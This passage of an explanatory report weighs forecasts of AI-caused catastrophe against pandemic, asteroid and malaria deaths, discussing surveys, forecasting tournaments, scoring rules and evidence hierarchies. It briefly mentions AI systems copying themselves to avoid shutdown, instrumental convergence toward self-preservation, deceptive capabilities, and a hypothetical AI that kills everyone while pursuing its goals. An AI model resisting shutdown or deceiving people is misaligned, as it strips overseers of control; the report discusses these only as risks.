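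The later estimate is 1.8 million higher. Half the gap comes from coronaviruses, which Fan and colleagues did not include, and the other half from a higher figure for influenza. Fan and colleagues describe their assumptions as conservative. For example, they assumed that the 1918 pandemic killed about 20 million people, although 14 million died in India alone, which had 18% of the world's population. They also expected a pandemic like that one about once in 100 to 200 years, and estimated that it would kill 21 to 33 million people today. Madhav and colleagues, who include coronaviruses, estimate that a respiratory pandemic kills at least 22 million people about once in 35 years.

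This is a big disagreement between two teams that share an author, the health economist Dean Jamison. But it matters less to a funder than the disagreement about AI, because both pandemic estimates are higher than malaria's 610,000 deaths, while the two median forecasts of AI extinction fall on either side of that number.

### What the pandemic model leaves out

Madhav and colleagues regard their estimate of 2.5 million as a lower bound, partly because they left out several sources of risk. They left out most of these for practical reasons. For instance, the death tolls from malaria and seasonal influenza are already well understood, and climate limits where mosquitoes can carry Zika. Three other omissions are more relevant to AI.

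The model excludes the deliberate release of a pathogen, which would require assumptions about what terrorists want and can do. It also excludes accidental releases, which depend on the safety practices of particular laboratories, and pathogens that scientists have not discovered or do not expect to infect people. The team points out that HIV would have been one of those pathogens not long ago.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that US research on potentially pandemic pathogens has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a pandemic. The paper multiplies both figures by eight to account for deliberate misuse and research in other countries, giving a range of 0.016% to 0.8%. Gryphon also estimated that a laboratory outbreak of naturally occurring influenza could kill between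 4 million and 80 million people. If the same range applied to these pathogens, deaths would average between 640 and 640,000 a year. That range is wide enough for a funder to justify either ignoring the problem or ranking it above malaria.

Both difficulties apply to an AI catastrophe. Like a laboratory accident or an attack, it would depend on people's choices, in this case those of developers, governments and users. It would also depend on properties of future systems that nobody has yet been able to study.

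### Why asteroids are easier

Even the critics of the AI forecasts accept that astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from smaller, more frequent ones. Impacts become rarer with size in a fairly regular way. To use invented numbers, suppose that objects at least 10 metres across hit the Earth once in ten years, and that impacts become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in diameter. Objects at least 1 kilometre across would then hit about once in 100,000 years.

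A large impact is the same kind of event as a small one, on a scale that physicists can calculate. A rock 100 times as wide as another of the same material has about a million times the mass, so at the same speed it carries about a million times the energy.

Astronomers can also check the estimate with telescope surveys of near-Earth objects, which count the asteroids that could hit us before any of them does. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) note in *Anthropic Shadow* that these surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the hazard. Epidemiologists can't make a similar check, because they can't list every animal virus capable of starting a pandemic and work out when each would reach people.

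Even this extrapolation is uncertain. The number of impactors may have varied over time, which an average over millions of years would hide. Craters last longer on the Moon than on Earth, but scientists can't date large numbers of them precisely, and most of the big ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago. Ćirković and colleagues also mention a slight possibility that astronomers have missed a population of large, dark objects. But astronomers can investigate these specific doubts.

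### What an absence of events shows

If a catastrophe has never happened, the record still tells us something about its probability. Suppose that an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this equal to 5%:

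(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Zero events in *n* trials therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. After 100 years without an event, the bound is about 3% a year.

That is a weak guarantee. If *p* were equal to the bound, (1 − *p*)ⁿ would be 5%, so the chance of at least one event in the next *n* years would be 95%. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without a catastrophe, which gives an upper bound of about 4% a year. The median AI expert's forecast of extinction, 3% by 2100, comes to about 0.04% a year. Even if the danger were constant, ruling out that forecast would take roughly 7,700 years without an extinction.

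Humanity's survival provides a much longer record, of at least 200,000 years. Applied to that record, the 3/*n* rule would limit the annual chance of extinction to about 1 in 67,000, with 95% confidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the same 200,000 years but wanted more certainty. They ruled out only rates that would have given our species less than about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, which produced an upper bound of 1 in 14,000 per year.

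This bound covers only natural hazards that have stayed constant or become less dangerous, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear and biological warfare. Our ancestors' survival is not evidence about the risk from AI, because they were never exposed to it.

The same problem arises within a short record if the hazard is growing. If a danger's annual probability has doubled every year and is now 1%, the probabilities over its whole history add up to less than 2%, so we would expect a clean record. Yet if the doubling continues, the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years is about 50%. The 3/*n* rule fails here because it treats the early, safe years as trials of the danger that people now face. We can't tell from the record whether AI is following this path.

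### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković and colleagues argue that a record without catastrophes can mislead us even when the hazard is constant. We can study only the histories that someone survived, because extinction leaves no one to study the others. They call the histories we could not have observed the anthropic shadow, and conclude that past frequencies lead us to underestimate the most destructive risks.

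Their example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Among 1,000 planets like ours, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those, so 550 planets would still have inhabitants. Only 50 of these 550, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took that frequency as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the probability that survivors find it in their past is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). When *Q* is zero, so is this probability, however large *P* is.

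Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument overlooks a piece of evidence, which is that we survived at all. If such eruptions were common and usually fatal, life would probably have ended long ago. We can see how much this matters by extending the example to 11 periods, in which the survivors find exactly one eruption. The table compares a true chance of 1 in 2 per period with a true chance of 1 in 11:

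| | Eruption chance of 1 in 2 | Eruption chance of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Ćirković and colleagues' argument concerns the second row. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are common, but survival itself is about 280 times as likely if they are rare. Together, these favour the lower rate by a factor of about 70, and that rate, 1 in 11, is exactly the frequency the survivors observed. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel in general, so over a long enough record the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true one.

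Thomas argues that our survival can count as evidence even though we could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen life on Earth end, so it can treat life's survival as ordinary evidence. A human with the same geological data has the same evidence about volcanoes and should reach the same estimate. The step from the Martian to the human depends on a disputed philosophical question about what people can learn from discovering which observer they are, and Thomas expects disagreement about it.

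Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the anthropic shadow more seriously than Thomas does, but in their basic model it raised the upper bound on the natural extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The effect became severe only when they assumed, implausibly in their view, that a species needs a nearly fixed amount of time to develop science.

Thomas has the stronger argument, since it would be odd to ignore survival when estimating how deadly the past was. But the result gives little reassurance about AI. It means that a long record of a constant hazard is useful evidence after all, and AI has no such record. Thomas accepts that there is little evidence about catastrophes that would come from new technology.

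### Which conditions AI catastrophe meets

AI catastrophe meets the formal requirements for calculating an average annual loss. The calculation needs only an event defined by its death toll and a probability for that event, and forecasters can supply both. The event doesn't have to have happened before, since Madhav and colleagues' estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year includes pandemics larger than any on record.

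AI catastrophe lacks most of the conditions that make the probability itself credible. People can count smaller accidents involving AI, but nobody has shown that their frequency predicts the frequency of a catastrophe, the way the frequency of small asteroid impacts predicts that of large ones. Forecasters also have no established theory to rely on, as they have physics for asteroids and epidemiology for pandemics. The hazard changes as developers build more capable systems, so even a long run of safe years would be weak evidence about later ones. Developers can test a system before they release it, which is a little like finding an asteroid before it hits, but they can't test systems that don't exist yet. AI catastrophe therefore resembles the deliberate releases and laboratory accidents that Madhav and colleagues left out of their catalogue more than the pandemics they included.

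## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and how far they can be checked

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe are all subjective judgments, because nobody has an equivalent of the telescope surveys that astronomers use to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he also said nobody knows how to estimate it. Researchers have tried to improve on single remarks by asking many people the same question, rewarding careful answers and letting the forecasters argue with each other.

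### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most elaborate of these attempts. Its 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, then merged these into mixed teams. In the final stage, each mixed team read a summary of another team's reasoning. Participants wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts throughout.

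For the extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. The median was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. The AI experts' upper quartile was 12%, so only about seven of them gave higher answers.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, and they could never reward a correct forecast of extinction. They therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. The reasoning is that careful people who study the same evidence should end up near the truth, so the best way for participants to predict each other's answers is to look for the truth themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this works only if more effort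 brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. Both conditions are doubtful here, because extra effort won't uncover much if there is little evidence to find, and anyone who enters a second tournament could start from the published medians of the first.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Their skill at this may reflect good judgement, or people with ordinary views may just find it easier to guess what others think. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of each forecast probably reflects a general view of how fragile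 the world is.

Commenters on the announcement, including some participants, suggested reasons why months of argument changed so few minds. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that anybody changes their mind in a comment thread.

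### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June 2026 wave, in which panel members forecast whether an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

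The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.

A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 800 million of the world's 8 billion people. Spread over the 74 years to 2100, the experts' medians give at least 216,000 expected deaths a year in the slow scenario and 1.1 million in the rapid one. Malaria's 610,000 deaths a year fall between the two. On these forecasts, whether a funder ranks AI catastrophe above malaria could depend on how quickly AI improves by 2030, which people will at least be able to observe.

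AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys a much broader population. In its 2023 round, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues responded (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The group published its latest round in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

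The main question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports quartiles of 1% and 25% for the latest round.

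A funder can't convert these answers into deaths per year, because the question has no deadline and humanity could be disempowered but still alive. Respondents who give the same number could also be thinking of quite different outcomes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem, because its deadline is close but its definition of catastrophe is very broad. It is a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous judgements over several rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts each rated whichever of 24 kinds of AI risk they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. In later rounds they saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons behind them,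 and could revise their own.

The top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if companies and governments take no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts estimated that cost-effective precautions would lower it to about 12%. These figures don't belong in a comparison of deaths either, because a software failure that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

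Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They could track response rates for only some of their recruitment methods. They invited 826 people through those methods, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. Of the full panel, 79% finished all three rounds.

| Exercise | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Result |
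|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 29 AI experts, 88 superforecasters | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | Medians of 3% and 0.38% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Expert panel | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median of 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| AI Impacts, answers from 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median of 10% |
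| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 AI risk experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean of 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |

People can soon check the Delphi forecasts, which is an advantage. Even with cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five risks a probability of 11% or 12% and the other 19 at least 5%. Together, these probabilities imply that an expected 1.5 or more of the 24 risks will reach the catastrophic level by September 2030. This sum holds even if the risks are linked, although one disaster could count under several headings. If none of the risks has reached that level by then, that will be some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic.

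### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a question can shift forecasts by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the 2023 round. The two descriptions differ, but hardly enough to justify gaps of more than half a century.

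*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a test that the tournament's organisers ran on the public. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median probability of 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

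Titotal attributes the change to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. People mostly use percentages for fairly common events and odds for rare ones, such as winning a lottery. The test doesn't show whether the low or the high figure is nearer the truth.

An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, because the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of five, from 3% to 0.6%, AI extinction would rank equally with malaria.

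Guesses about most quantities have natural limits. For instance, titotal notes that the population of Tanzania cannot exceed that of the world. Small probabilities have no comparable lower limit, so one forecaster can write 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100 million without either finding their own answer absurd. Trying to be modest can also raise an estimate. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may think 5% is a humble estimate of the chance of an eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, but titotal puts it at about 1 in 14,000.

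### The accuracy check

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, though members of the public did far worse.

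Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
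| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If we count them as one, the experts' forecasts fit the results about three times better. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the factor would be about 65. The experts' advantage is real, but it is not a reason to prefer their views on extinction.

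Both groups expected too much of green technology, so optimism about technology in general doesn't explain the pattern either. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

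The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero. This is the most important result for a funder, which could have relied on the most accurate participants if they had all given similar probabilities of extinction. There were only 38 short-run questions, so a weak link could have gone undetected. For now, a good record on these questions does not help a funder judge whether 3% or 0.38% is nearer the truth.

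Superforecasters may still have reason to raise their forecasts. They gave only a 1% chance that by 2030 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that human-level AI exists, so most of them must have pictured slow progress. The LEAP experts thought that rapid progress would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about five. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five would give 1.9%, well above the 0.6% threshold. This calculation is speculative because the LEAP forecasts concern a different event and come from different people.

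More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. In a follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried and sceptical forecasters to look for evidence that would change their minds sooner. One of the strongest candidates was a finding, by the AI testing organisation METR or a similar group, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them, though theoretical arguments had not.

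### Narayanan and Kapoor's three premises

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking for trust based on a track record. They argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class of past cases always involves some judgement. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasting, has argued that Greece's possible exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction caused by AI is much less like anything in the past. That seems right, but they call this a difference of degree, which supports wide uncertainty better than ignoring the forecasts. They offer no rule for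 how dissimilar past cases must be before they become useless for forecasting.

A Sherlock Holmes story illustrates how a theory can produce a probability. Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel in one of six busts, and he knows which busts are left. AI forecasters have no such theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on shaky assumptions and don't address whether people could control such a system. Tournament participants' written reasons were mostly speculation about what a superintelligent AI might want. In one scenario, the AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

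A forecast that breaks the event into steps can hide the same guesswork, even though it looks more rigorous. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal describes it, Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones, so the true probability was higher. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the steps towards an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake.

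Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other subjects does not justify trusting someone's forecast of AI extinction either. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at one subject need not carry over to another. Extinction forecasts themselves take too long to check. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even thousands of resolved questions would not show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks.

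### How many questions a test would need

They support this claim with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. G knows it too, but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities that are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. How many questions must each of them answer before F has a 95% chance of getting the better average score?

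The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 1% loses 4.6 points if the event happens (ln(0.01) ≈ −4.6) and 0.01 points if it doesn't. Only 1% of the questions have true probabilities below G's minimum of 0.01, and on those G's expected score is lower by an amount of order 0.01. Averaged across all questions, G's disadvantage is of order 0.0001, the square of its minimum.

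Luck has a far larger effect, since Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. The standard deviation of the average over *N* questions is then about √(0.1/*N*), which is as small as ε² only when *N* is of order 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, G's disadvantage is even smaller, of order ε³, so *N* rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect this kind of overestimation from a track record.

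The mathematics is sound as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but two features of the example make the test harder than it needs to be. F and G answer different questions, so one may score better just by getting luckier questions, and 99% of the questions provide no information about how G handles small risks. In the author's own calculation below, F and G answer the same questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1%.

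Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5%, F forecasts 0.5% and G forecasts 1%. Under logarithmic scoring, if the event doesn't happen, F scores ln(0.995) − ln(0.99) ≈ 0.005 more than G. If it happens, F scores ln(0.01) − ln(0.005) ≈ 0.69 less. F's expected lead on this question is 0.995 × 0.005 − 0.005 × 0.69 ≈ 0.0015.

Over the whole range from 0 to 1%, the expected lead averages about 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. After *N* questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025*N* and its standard deviation is 0.05√*N*. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

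0.0025*N* = 1.645 × 0.05√*N*

This gives √*N* ≈ 33 and *N* ≈ 1,100. So about a thousand questions are enough, compared with 100 million in the original example. Only five or six of the events would happen, which is too few for the normal distribution to fit well, and a more exact calculation gives about 1,400. Most of the improvement remains if we make only one of the two changes:

| Questions needed under the logarithmic score | True probabilities from 0 to 100% | True probabilities from 0 to 1% |
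|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | about 2 billion | about 100,000 |
| F and G answer the same questions | about 140,000 | about 1,400 |

The top left figure corresponds to Narayanan and Kapoor's example and is higher than theirs because it includes constants that they left out.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. They expect three of the events to happen, but almost certainly none will. By the 3/*n* rule, seeing no events in 300 trials is just enough to reject a probability of 1%, and this test doesn't require a perfect forecaster for comparison.

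In practice, the test would need more questions than this, because forecasters make many kinds of errors and rare events often happen together. The project would be large but possible. A funder could pay for a set of questions about, say, bank failures, dam collapses and outbreaks in named districts over the next year.

But this answers only the statistical part of the argument. A forecaster who passed would have shown skill at estimating rare events that have precedents, mostly from public base rates. Failing would be a reason to doubt a forecaster, especially one who had given every event a probability of at least 1%. Nobody knows whether those who passed would also be better at forecasting AI extinction, and the tournament's near-zero correlations are not encouraging.

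Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes forecasts upwards. Anyone who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster should choose a number from the high end of their range. Their footnote explains it better: the score rewards forecasting the mean of the range. If someone thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the mean is about 5%. That may feel too high as a best guess, but it is the right number for calculating expected deaths.

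### What a number adds

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and formerly worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, defended numbers as a way to communicate in her reply to the essay. People understand phrases such as "very unlikely" in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks by how much. She argues that they too have a model of the future, and that stating it in numbers would let others examine it.

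She also values how forecasts change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 45% by 28 January and raised it again to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

Hickman's example for AI is a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, although Hickman doesn't say so. A 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction after it imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The sceptic would have to change one of the three numbers, but nobody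 would have noticed the problem if they had only said "very unlikely".

That is a good case for asking people to state probabilities, but a weaker one for ranking AI against malaria. The Ukraine question resolved within weeks, so readers could learn how far to trust the forecasters. Hickman also says the exact spread of extinction forecasts matters less to policymakers than the warning signs forecasters identify along the way, but a funder comparing expected deaths needs the probability itself to be right.

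### Who becomes a forecaster

The median forecast will be wrong if the people who answer are unusually worried or calm, however carefully each of them thinks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the numbers to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will transform the world, and someone who believes that can easily imagine it going badly. Concern about AI risk is also common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and overlaps with the forecasting community. In the tournament, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup.

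An event at Harvard University shows how large the effect of self-selection could be. Before it began, the organisers asked the audience a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Self-selection may not account for the whole difference, because the question had changed and the event took place more than two years after that survey.

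The AI Impacts survey avoids the worst of this problem by inviting everyone who published at certain venues, but nine in ten didn't reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 questions and the survey's links to effective altruism. In *FAQ*, Grace defends the method as much stronger than usual for surveys of AI researchers, and notes that a larger survey had a response rate of only 4%. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the people who answered the AI Impacts survey resemble those who didn't.

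A commenter on an AI Impacts post that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. In the latest round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If they were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would make up (51/3) ÷ (51/3 + 49), or about 26%, of all the invited researchers. The true median would then be below 10%, though about a quarter of the field would still give a very high number.

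Some evidence suggests a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts believes its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who see new systems first, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, also with a response rate of 10%, and found that the least worried were the least familiar with AI safety research. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Some low forecasts may therefore come from people who don't know the main arguments.

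But Field's result doesn't show that reading about safety would make other people more worried, because those who are already worried are more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasts could be too low but set the possibility aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. A research funder has less reason to set it aside, since an underestimate can send money to the wrong problem as easily as an overestimate can.

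Agreement among AI models doesn't help settle the direction of the bias. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers from 241 models, and its 10% figure matches the AI Impacts median. But the models learned from text that people wrote, which probably includes many of these forecasts.

Better sampling would help more. In another forum comment on the AI Impacts post, someone proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering each $100 to answer, which would cost at most $400,000 in payments. If most of them replied, the results would show how much of the 10% median comes from who chose to respond.

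## Where forecasts stand in hierarchies of evidence

Even a perfectly sampled survey of AI researchers would still collect opinions, which the best-known rankings of medical evidence put below every kind of clinical study. A health funder that follows those rankings seems to have a simple reason to leave forecasts of AI catastrophe out of comparisons with disease.

### The evidence pyramid

An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how trustworthy their results are. Teachers often draw it as a pyramid, with the types most open to bias at the base. In 2009 the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine published a version with five levels for questions about treatment, prevention and the causes of harm. The table simplifies the copy in *Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and Lower-Limb Movements*, a review of dementia research.

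| Level | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised controlled trials and systematic reviews of them |
| 2 | Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time |
| 3 | Case–control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't |
| 4 | Case series, which describe patients without a comparison group |
| 5 | Expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal, or reasoning from physiology, laboratory research or "first principles" |

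Randomised trials rank highest because researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups should differ only by chance when the trial begins. In a cohort study, patients and doctors choose the treatment, so the patients who get it may already be healthier than those who don't.

Weak evidence is sometimes right, but nobody can tell in advance when, as the history of hormone replacement therapy shows. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, recall that observational studies in the 1990s suggested the therapy greatly reduced heart disease after the menopause, and many doctors enthusiastically encouraged it. Randomised trials later showed that the benefit was false, at least for women well past the menopause. But equally weak evidence that the therapy raised the risk of breast cancer turned out to be correct.

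Opinion has fared worse than observational studies. According to JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion Definition*, advocates of evidence-based healthcare have been "brutally explicit" from the start in rejecting opinion as a basis for decisions.

### How GRADE works

Many guideline writers now use a more flexible system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than 110 organisations endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. Its users rate the whole body of evidence for each outcome separately, such as deaths or strokes, instead of rating a single study. They rate the evidence high, moderate, low or very low, depending on how confident they are that the estimated effect is close to the true one.

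Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons to lower the rating:

- *Risk of bias*: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- *Imprecision*: the studies had too few patients or events to give a precise answer.
- *Inconsistency*: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
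- *Indirectness*: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question.
- *Publication bias*: researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished.

Three things can also raise the rating: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and remaining biases that would have made the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose two small trials find that a drug prevents deaths in young adults, and a panel wants to know whether to give it to people over 80. The evidence starts at high, loses one level for imprecision and another for indirectness, and ends at low.

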